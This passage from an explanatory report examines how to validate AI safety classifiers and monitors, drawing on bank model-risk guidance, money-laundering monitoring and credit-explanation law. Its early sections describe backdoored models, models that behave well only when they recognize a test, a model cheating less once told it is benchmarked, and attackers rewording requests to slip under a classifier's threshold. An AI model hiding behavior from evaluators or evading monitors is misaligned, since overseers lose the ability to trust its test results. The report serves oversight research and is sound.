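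Both previous methods require the overseer to guess which texts or concepts to try. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to look for the directions in which the difference is largest.

Suppose that one small part of the model turns two numbers into two others, and that fine-tuning changed its table of weights by

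Δ*W* = [3 0; 4 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Any input with a 1 in first place now produces an output that is (3, 4) higher than before, and the second input has no such effect. The main direction of change is therefore (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4) scaled to length 1. In a real model, the method collects many such directions from every layer. While the model runs, software records how closely its activations usually align with each direction and flags any request that falls outside the usual range.

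The method's main use is finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model ignore its safety training. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost never type it by accident. In 13 models with planted backdoors, the method flagged between 44% and 100% of the responses to requests containing the trigger, with false-positive rates below 1.2%. Steering activations away from the flagged direction stopped the attack completely in nine of the 13 models. Applied to ordinary open models, the method revealed training on marketing strategies and on prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan could check several of these findings for one model, OLMo, because its developers had published the training data.

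This method could apply directly to a safety classifier that a developer fine-tuned from a language model. Someone who poisoned the training data could teach the classifier to pass any request that contains a certain phrase, without changing its measured miss rate. But the overseer needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and a probe trained from scratch has no earlier weights to subtract. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried the method without the weights from before fine-tuning, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

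Finding nothing would not be conclusive, even with complete access to the model. Theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have some hidden behavior that no feasible inspection of its weights would find.

### Can tests show that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and official guidelines increasingly require evidence that tests can't provide. They reviewed 21 governance documents, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53, and argue that such documents presume someone can verify that a model has no hidden objectives, resists loss of control and has limits on its catastrophic capabilities. Their central premise is that a model hiding a property during evaluation leaves the same record as one without it. If so, no number of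 clean test results can rule the property out. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't check it reproducibly or the evidence doesn't support it.

A test that finds a dangerous capability establishes that it exists, and they consider tests sufficient to establish bounds on bias and robustness. They object to using tests to claim that something hidden is absent.

The premise is strictly true only of a model that recognizes every test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of relevant situations, but never when it recognizes a test:

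| Share of tests recognized | Failure rate in tests | Chance of 299 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | under 0.0001% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 86% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would probably still fail at least once if it recognized 90% of tests. If it recognized 99%, passing every test would be almost worthless as evidence, and current models are moving toward that rate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), one sentence telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark lowered its rate of cheating on an artificial task from 34% to 7%. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

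Anthropic has published a broader measurement for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge concluded from the model's internals that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, an overseer can't tell which row of the table applies.

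Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which internal probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. Based on the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025, they judge that independent evaluators usually lack the access needed to run such probes. They consider internal methods too immature to close the gap alone, and propose adding three kinds of internal evidence to these agreements: probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, which replaces some activations to see which ones cause a behavior.

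The case for internal tools is mixed. In *AuditBench*, the best black-box tools beat them, although Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors that read a model's internal judgment of harm with the model's own refusals. For a fair comparison, the paper sets each monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused. The monitor's gain is then

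Δ = −*π*(1 − *h*₁) + (1 − *π*)*h*₂

where *π* is the share of harmful requests that the model refused, *h*₁ is the share of those that the monitor flags, and *h*₂ is the share it flags among the harmful requests that the model answered. Suppose that the model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the monitor flags 72 of these and 6 of the other 20. Then Δ = −0.08 + 0.06 = −0.02, so the monitor catches 78 requests and the refusals catch 80. The paper's finding, that such monitors work no better than the model's behavior, means that a high detection rate alone is no argument for a probe. The probe could still be useful as a second layer. In this example, the two together would catch 86 harmful requests, at the cost of up to twice as many false alarms.

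Internal evidence is useful because a model that controls its answers may not control its activations. But internal tools have a version of the problem that Seth and Sankarapu find in tests. Developers train a probe for deception on known examples of deception, so if it detects nothing, the model may be honest, or it may deceive in a way that the examples didn't cover.

The argument is weaker for a separate safety classifier than for the main model. A classifier with fixed weights and settings gives the same input the same score in a test as in real use, and it has no need to conceal an objective from an overseer. Most of what an overseer has to establish about it, such as its error rates for specified kinds of requests and groups of users, is the kind of claim that Seth and Sankarapu accept tests can support. Backdoors are the exception, because no ordinary test would contain the trigger.

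In self-assessment, the main model is its own monitor, so a model that deceived a user could also lie in its assessment of the conversation. An overseer should therefore not accept self-assessment as evidence of the model's own honesty, even if the method is very good at detecting fraud by users.

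## Independent validation under bank model-risk guidance

Tests and internal inspection produce evidence about a control, but someone still has to decide whether that evidence is good enough to let the control run. Banks have long had to make this decision about their own models, and US regulators have published guidance on how to make it. The guidance doesn't apply to AI companies, but it addresses problems they share with banks, such as who should check a model that even its builders can't fully explain, and what to do when the data for checking it don't exist.

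### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risks of such models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation. SR 11-7 added development, use and governance, because even an accurate model can cause losses if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose. The letter mentions only the experience of "the past several years," which included the financial crisis, when many models badly underestimated losses on mortgages.

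The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and in 2021 the agencies added a statement on systems that detect money laundering. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced both documents with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. These are the main differences:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
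| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
| What model risk means | Potential for adverse consequences | Potential for adverse financial consequences |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the result | Rigor matters more than organizational structure |
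| Documentation | Enough for an outsider to understand the model | "Adequate" |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply, although the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone." A footnote in SR 26-2 clarifies that regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who finds that nobody validated an important model therefore has to show that one of these resulted.

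### What validators do

The process starts with an inventory of the bank's models that includes enough information to understand the risks of each. An AI company's inventory would list every classifier, probe, steering vector and optimized safety prompt. The guidance also covers risk across several models, which can fail together if they depend on the same data or assumptions. For example, a probe and another classifier might fail together if they were trained on the same generated examples.

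The bank then judges each model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) and purpose. Material models get a thorough review. For immaterial ones, the bank may just monitor performance and watch for changes that would make them material. An AI company couldn't adopt this measure unchanged, because SR 26-2 defines model risk in financial terms. A chemical-weapons classifier could miss a request that leads to many deaths without costing its developer much money, so the company would have to include harm to other people when judging materiality.

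Validation has three components. The first is conceptual soundness, meaning the design makes sense for its purpose. In a credit model, validators can compare each part with what lenders know about borrowers. If higher debts lowered the predicted risk of default, the developers would have to explain why. A large classifier's weights have no comparable theory behind them. SR 26-2 accepts that in such cases, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than evaluating a theory. Both substitutes provide weaker evidence, since a direction's label can be wrong and classifiers with similar training can share mistakes.

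The second component, outcomes analysis, compares a model's output with what later happened. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank should see about 200 defaults. Chance alone would rarely move that total by more than 28 if borrowers default independently, so 320 defaults would give the bank good reason to adjust or rebuild the model. Lenders can't check their refusals this way, because they never learn whether those applicants would have repaid, whereas safety teams can't check the cases the control allowed.

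When a bank lacked the data for an important validation tool, SR 11-7 advised it to pay even more attention to the model's limitations, inform senior management, and consider restricting the model's use or adding other controls. The closest passage in SR 26-2 concerns models that a bank urgently needs before validation is complete. A safety classifier is always used before its validation is complete, because nobody can finish the part that depends on knowing what the classifier missed.

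Ongoing monitoring, the third component, checks whether a model still works as products, customers and markets change. For a safety classifier, the relevant changes would include new attacks and new versions of the chatbot it protects.

All of this depends on effective challenge, which is critical review by experts who are independent and have enough standing to force changes. Each quality is of little use without the others. Outsiders whom a company pays to attack a classifier may have expertise and independence but no power to delay a release. The engineer who trained the classifier isn't independent, despite perhaps having both expertise and power. SR 26-2 keeps all three conditions but is less strict about where validators sit in the organization.

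Banks also buy models from vendors who keep the code, data or methods secret. The agencies still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the product's design and data, validate it, and monitor its results. A bank that licenses a chatbot with a built-in safety classifier could test it on its own customers' questions, and should document and justify any threshold it changes. The bank probably couldn't assess how the vendor labeled the training examples. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that broader guidance on suppliers was still a proposal in November.

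### Which controls count as models

The definition of a model in SR 26-2 excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. This exclusion leads to odd results for safety controls such as the toy chemistry classifier's formula and the written rule that restates it, which make the same decision on every request.

The formula uses a statistical method to produce a numerical estimate, so it is a model if it counts as complex. The rule is not a model if a person wrote it from experience, but it may be one if someone derived it from the formula's results, because statistical theory then arguably lies behind its design. Only a model would get full validation, although a wrong refusal harms the chemistry student equally in either case. Treating the two differently makes some sense, since anyone can read the rule and object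 to it, whereas the formula needs testing. But the rule needs testing too, because reading it doesn't reveal how often it blocks harmless requests.

It is harder to tell whether the guidance covers controls built on language models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or act on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving," but the guidance applies to other AI models. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifier started as a language model that generates text, and fine-tuning turned it into one that returns a score. A probe is a small statistical classifier, but its inputs come from inside a generative model. The exclusion may or may not cover these two. It presumably covers optimized prompts and steering vectors, which do nothing without the generative model they act on, and gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning and verdict.

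A bank still has to manage the risk of tools that SR 26-2 excludes. The agencies expect it to use its general risk-management practices to determine the right controls for them, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are not exempt. Two opinion pieces in American Banker disagree about how much this helps. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to resolve many concerns about AI themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing expectations still apply and that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. Both can be right, because a bank may have a duty to control a language-model classifier without any official description of how to validate it.

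### What regulators have said about generative AI

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, announced that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On July 9, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there was no public sign of it by early December.

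An OCC report listed lack of explainability and difficulties with validation among the problems of advanced AI, according to the law firm Goodwin in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026) that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

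On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners that takes its title from a recent executive order's term for AI. It mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and it suggests classifying them by the consequences of failure, the degree of autonomy and the amount of human oversight, not by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By that reasoning, the chemistry formula and the equivalent written rule should get the same scrutiny.

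*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers validation and monitoring. Under the framework, some model-risk principles "may be instructive," with the frequency and independence of checks adapted to how fast a system changes and how unpredictable it is. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and for a safety control the rare events matter most. The framework sets no expectations for banks, so an examiner can use it to decide what to ask but can't fault a bank for departing from it.

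### Monitoring for money laundering

The bank systems most like safety classifiers are those that look for money laundering. Both search a large volume of ordinary activity for rare wrongdoing by people who are trying to avoid detection. US law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, and a monitoring system selects cases for analysts to investigate. Many systems use written scenarios, such as repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the level above which banks must report cash transactions. Others use models that score customers or transactions, often trained with analysts' past decisions as labels.

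Banks seldom learn whether a customer they reported was laundering money. Their outcome data are mostly investigators' judgments, so AI safety teams have more in common with these investigators than with lenders.

To test an alert threshold, banks investigate samples of cases on both sides of it. Practitioners call this above-the-line and below-the-line testing. Above the threshold, they check how many alerts were worth investigating. Below it, analysts investigate cases that triggered no alert as if they had. Suppose that a system scores a million cases a month and sends an alert at 70 or above. These numbers are invented:

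| Score | Cases | Investigated | Suspicious | Estimate for all cases in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 300 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| 70–79 | 900 | 300 | 18 | 54 |
| 60–69 | 2,400 | 300 | 6 | 48 |
| 50–59 | 6,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 to 60 |
| Under 50 | 990,400 | 0 | unknown | unknown |

Lowering the threshold to 60 would add 2,400 investigations and uncover about 48 more suspicious cases, or one for every 50 investigations, compared with one for about every 17 in the band just above the current threshold. The estimate of 48 is rough because it comes from a sample with six suspicious cases, which is consistent with anything from about 18 to 103 in the whole band. The sample from the 50s found no suspicious cases, but that band is so large that it could still contain about 60.

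Sampling just below the threshold works well against people who adapt only as much as they have to. If launderers learn that a scenario flags deposits between $8,000 and $10,000, some will deposit $7,900, and analysts who sample there will find them. An attacker who rewords a forbidden request until a safety classifier allows it may also end up just below the classifier's threshold.

For a safety team, this method can be much more efficient than random sampling. In the earlier example, with 50 missed harmful exchanges among 10 million, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would probably find nothing. If 30 of the 50 are among the 20,000 exchanges scoring just below the threshold, a reviewer who reads 2,000 of those at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one.

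The other 20 could be anywhere among almost 10 million exchanges, and they may come from the most skilled attackers. A request in a cipher that the classifier doesn't recognize might score close to zero. Attackers usually fail several times before they succeed, so reviewers could also find some of these by sampling the unflagged exchanges that follow a series of flags on the same account. Even then, reviewers would usually have only the text of the conversations, whereas a bank's investigators can examine a customer's business and other accounts and ask what a payment was for.

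### A validation report for a safety classifier

Suppose that a validator is reviewing a classifier that screens a public chatbot for help with chemical weapons. With full cooperation from the developer, a report based on the bank guidance could look like this:

| Heading | Contents | Can the validator fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and permitted use | Written policy, products covered, uses ruled out | Yes |
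| 2. Inventory entry | Version, threshold, chatbot it protects, related controls | Yes |
| 3. Materiality | Number of exchanges screened, harm if the control fails | First part only; the harm is a guess |
| 4. Development data | How the developer generated, labeled and filtered examples | Mostly; few labels have recorded reasons |
| 5. Conceptual soundness | Why the design should separate harmful from harmless requests | Partly, through benchmarks and interpretability |
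| 6. False positives | Error rates for ordinary users, chemists and other groups | Yes |
| 7. Misses on test requests | Upper bounds for each category in the policy | Yes, for the kinds of requests tested |
| 8. Resistance to attack | Results, with the attackers' skills, tools and hours | Yes, but only for those attackers |
| 9. Misses in actual use | Share of real harmful requests that the control allowed | No |
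| 10. Monitoring plan | Samples around the threshold, changes that require a new review | Yes |
| 11. Limitations and decision | Conditions of approval and who accepted the remaining risk | Yes |

For a credit model, a bank would fill in the ninth heading by counting defaults. For the safety classifier, the validator might write: "Unknown. A sample of 2,000 exchanges just below the threshold contained three harmful ones, which suggests about 30 in that band. We have no estimate for exchanges with lower scores." This is more useful than omitting the heading, because readers might otherwise assume that the seventh heading answers the question, when it covers only requests that testers thought of.

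The gap should also affect the decision under the last heading. Following SR 11-7's advice on missing data, the validator could limit the classifier's approval to the chatbot version tested and require a second safeguard that works differently. A validator with enough standing could also refuse approval until the developer has sampled below the threshold, while one without that standing can only record the gap.

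A validator can fill the section under the fifth heading with material that seems to explain why the control works but doesn't, such as a list of named internal features or a chart of agreement with three other classifiers. The validator should state what each result rules out. For instance, agreement with a classifier trained on experts' own labels makes it less likely that the generated examples taught the control an eccentric idea of harm, but it doesn't rule out a blind spot that the experts share.

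### The UK and Canada

CRA notes that countries' approaches to model and AI risk increasingly diverge. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a method that outputs only a verdict such as "block", without a score, can qualify. The PRA also expects banks to consider applying the relevant parts of the model-risk process to complex rule-based methods that have a material effect on decisions. A British bank would therefore have less reason than an American one to treat a trained classifier and an equivalent set of rules differently.

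Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on May 1, 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Neither document excludes generative AI as SR 26-2 does, so a bank in either country has a clearer starting point for validating a language-model classifier, although it still won't have the missing outcome data.

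### Does validation become paperwork?

Critics complain that validation under SR 11-7 became a compliance exercise. A vendor's blog, RiskTemplate (2026), describes validation teams that applied fixed annual reviews to models that updated in real time. It also quotes Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, who said the old guidance "adversely impacted banks' ability to innovate." Bankers have an interest in lighter supervision, but the OCC had also seen part of the problem. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the agency had to correct misinterpretations of the guidance and confirm that small banks do not have to validate their models every year.

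The same habit could weaken the validation of safety classifiers. A developer may change a threshold several times between annual reviews, while attackers share new methods every week. A validator could fill in all 11 headings and carefully describe every unknown, yet have no effect on the control.

SR 11-7 contains a good reply, which is that the quality of validation shows partly in what people do about the issues it finds. An overseer can check this by asking which validation reports led to a new threshold, a narrower use or a delayed release. If a company has validated 50 controls and changed none of them, its validators probably lack either independence or standing. Getting rid of the documents wouldn't fix that, and for a trained control it would remove the only record of why people made the choices behind it.

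SR 26-2 addresses the complaint about annual reviews by dropping the fixed schedule. Getting banks to do the work is harder, because the guidance isn't enforceable. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Bank examiners can still rely on the law against unsafe and unsound practices. If an AI company adopted the validation process without an outside examiner, its validators would have only as much standing as its managers chose to give them.

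## Giving reasons for a single decision: the rules in credit

A validation report describes a model's performance over thousands of cases, but a person the model has turned down wants to know about their own. Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to send people they refuse credit an adverse action notice, which states the specific reasons for the refusal. This duty applies however the lender made the decision, so lenders and regulators have already had to work out what counts as a reason when a rule exists only as numbers.

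### What a lender must tell an applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress added a duty to give reasons for denying credit. Lenders who must explain their decisions find it harder to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can improve their finances or correct a mistake. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state their principal reasons specifically. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or a failing score. The duty also applies when a lender closes an existing credit account or refuses to raise a credit limit.

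The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation, and its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

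The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires anyone who turns a person down because of a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file, to give that person notice. If the decision used a credit score, the notice must include the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. These factors explain the score but not necessarily the refusal. For example, high card balances might have lowered an applicant's score, while the lender refused the loan because of unstable income. The lender would then have to disclose both.

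The FCRA duty also depends on where the information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused over a rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained it. Landlords that reject a prospective tenant and banks that refuse someone an account may owe an FCRA notice, but the FCRA doesn't require them to give reasons.

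### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. One, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defense. A footnote added that explanations computed after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is.

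The following year, the CFPB addressed the sample forms that many lenders use, which include a checklist of common reasons. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on the list if it wasn't the real one. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to name the type of shop, not just "purchasing history."

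Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a notice that covered 67 documents. It gave general reasons, including a wish to reduce compliance burdens and its plans to do less enforcement. It said many of its past guidance documents had misread the law, but didn't identify an error in either circular. It also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final."

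The duty itself remains, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. In comments to members of Congress, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues that the circulars' reasoning is still sound (NCLC 2026). A court might well agree, since the text of the law makes no exception for complicated models. But the clearest statement of that position is no longer in federal guidance, and the agency that made it has announced that it will enforce less.

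The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices. The most important removes the "effects test," under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even if nobody intended them. The other two concern lending programs for disadvantaged groups and discouraging people from applying. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations challenged the changes in a federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. Without the effects test, exposing discrimination depends more on individual notices, which are poorly suited to it. A thousand applicants could each receive an accurate notice citing "length of residence" without any of them learning that the factor mostly excluded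 immigrants.

Some states are going further. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a Colorado law will, from January 1, 2027, require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct errors. This would help customers find mistakes in their records, but a complete list doesn't show which items mattered to the decision.

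### Picking reasons from a points score

With a traditional scorecard, the lender gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. The reasons for a refusal are the factors on which the applicant lost the most points. The lender has to decide what to measure the loss against. Under the official interpretation, it may compare the applicant either with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants.

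Suppose that the pass mark is 140 and an applicant scores 90:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 45 | 58 | 13 | 70 | 25 |
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 40 | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 27 | 17 | 28 | 18 |
| Recent applications | 15 | 15 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 90 | 140 | 50 | 156 | 66 |

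Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's main problem is debt, followed by a short credit history. Compared with all applicants, the main problem is payment history, followed by debt. A lender that gives three reasons will name the same three either way. A lender that gives only two will mention the late payments only if it uses the second comparison, and the regulation permits either notice. So there may be no single correct ranking of the reasons, even when anyone can read the whole model.

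### Complex models: Shapley values and counterfactuals

A complex model may not give each factor its own points, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Shapley values are a common way to assign points anyway. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. In credit, they assign each of the applicant's characteristics a share of the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and that of a reference applicant.

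A hypothetical model predicts a 4% risk of default for a reference applicant with no late payments, low debt and a long credit history. Late payments add 5 percentage points. High debt and a short history add nothing separately, but together they add 7 points. The lender refuses anyone above 10%. An applicant with all three has a predicted risk of 4 + 5 + 7 = 16%.

To calculate the Shapley values, start with the reference applicant, switch to the real applicant's characteristics one at a time, and record how much each switch raises the risk. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

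| Order of switching | Late payments | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, debt, history | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Late payments, history, debt | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Debt, late payments, history | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Debt, history, late payments | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| History, late payments, debt | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| History, debt, late payments | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **5** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

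The three values add up to 12 percentage points, the whole difference between 4% and 16%. Late payments have the largest value, so a lender using this method would list them as the main reason.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change, preferably a small one, that would have reversed the decision. Without the late payments, this applicant's risk would be 11%, still too high. With low debt it would be 9%, and the lender would approve the loan. A long credit history would also lower it to 9%, but the applicant can't acquire one quickly. The most useful counterfactual is therefore "you would have been approved with less debt," which leaves out the factor that Shapley values rank first.

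Both calculations are correct. An applicant told only about the late payments might pay every bill on time for a year and be refused again. A notice that cited only the debt would show the applicant what to do, but it would omit the largest contribution to the risk, and the official interpretation forbids leaving out a principal reason. A lender could avoid both problems by giving the ranked factors and a counterfactual, though Regulation B does not require the counterfactual.

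Shapley values also depend on the reference applicant, just as the points lost in a scorecard depend on the comparison group. If the reference applicant had late payments too, the calculation would start at 9%, and late payments would have a value of zero. A model with 20 factors has over a million combinations to evaluate, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. The software may also test the model on impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year credit history, for whom the predictions may be meaningless.

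### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues found such disagreements in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists for a study published in 2022, and 21 had come across conflicting explanations in their work. They also compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including one of German credit records, and the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most and in what order. The data scientists had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations, and many used the method they preferred.

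FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, worked with Stanford researchers to test explanation tools on credit models of varying complexity. The tools included open-source ones and proprietary ones from seven companies. Their 2022 report was more encouraging, because some tools could identify features that drove a model's refusals. But no tool was best for every purpose, and the quality of the results depended on how people chose and used the tool.

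An overseer can run a similar check on a lender's notices. If a notice lists debt and late payments as the principal reasons, changing those two inputs to typical values should move the model's prediction much more than changing two inputs chosen at random. This can expose a tool that produces plausible reasons unrelated to the model's behavior. If several rankings of the reasons pass, the check can't decide between them. To avoid picking the least embarrassing explanation in each case, the lender should choose a method and a reference group in advance and use them for everyone.

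### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union grants a more general right. Its data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved." The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the check had worked.

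The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, whereas the US rules rely mainly on lists of factors.

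Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy to withhold an explanation. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't make a blanket exclusion for trade secrets from the right of access.

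Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision made using a high-risk AI system. Whoever used the system must explain its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but that entry exempts systems used to detect financial fraud.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems of this type to December 2, 2027. The postponement covers the chapter that determines which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The right may therefore already exist in law, but a lender can argue that it has no practical effect until December 2027. A chatbot's safety classifier isn't on the high-risk list in any case, so a user whose request is blocked would usually have no claim under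 Article 86. A user whose account is suspended might have a claim under the GDPR if the suspension was automatic and affected them seriously enough.

### The Earnest settlement

Accurate reasons also depend on the software around a model. In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that Earnest used a three-stage algorithmic process with "knockout rules," which reject an application outright. The state's attorney general alleged that one of these rules refused applicants because of their immigration status, and that the company's models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The allegations also included inaccurate adverse action notices, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts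 AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the claims.

National Law Review attributes the reasons allegedly missing from Earnest's notices to limitations in the design of its systems, which had little to do with unreadable weights. A decision made by a knockout rule is one of the easiest to explain, since the rule is written and the lender only has to name the fact that triggered it. But if the software that writes the notices doesn't receive a record of which rule was triggered, it can't give the right reason. The same article reports that underwriters could allegedly override the models without written policies. When a person makes the decision, the reasons have to come from what that person reviewed, so a notice based on the model's score would also be wrong.

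The settlement requires annual fair lending tests, the removal of certain variables and reports to the attorney general. It also shows that a state can act against inaccurate notices while the CFPB is doing less. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) notes that the settlement is an assurance of discontinuance, which replaces a court order, and requires a detailed governance structure.

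### Describing a decision and justifying it

An explanation can describe how a model reached a decision, or it can justify the decision. Regulation B mostly requires description. "Age of automobile" may accurately describe what the model used, but the applicant could reasonably ask why a lender should refuse people with old cars. The lender can leave that question unanswered in the notice because it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted.

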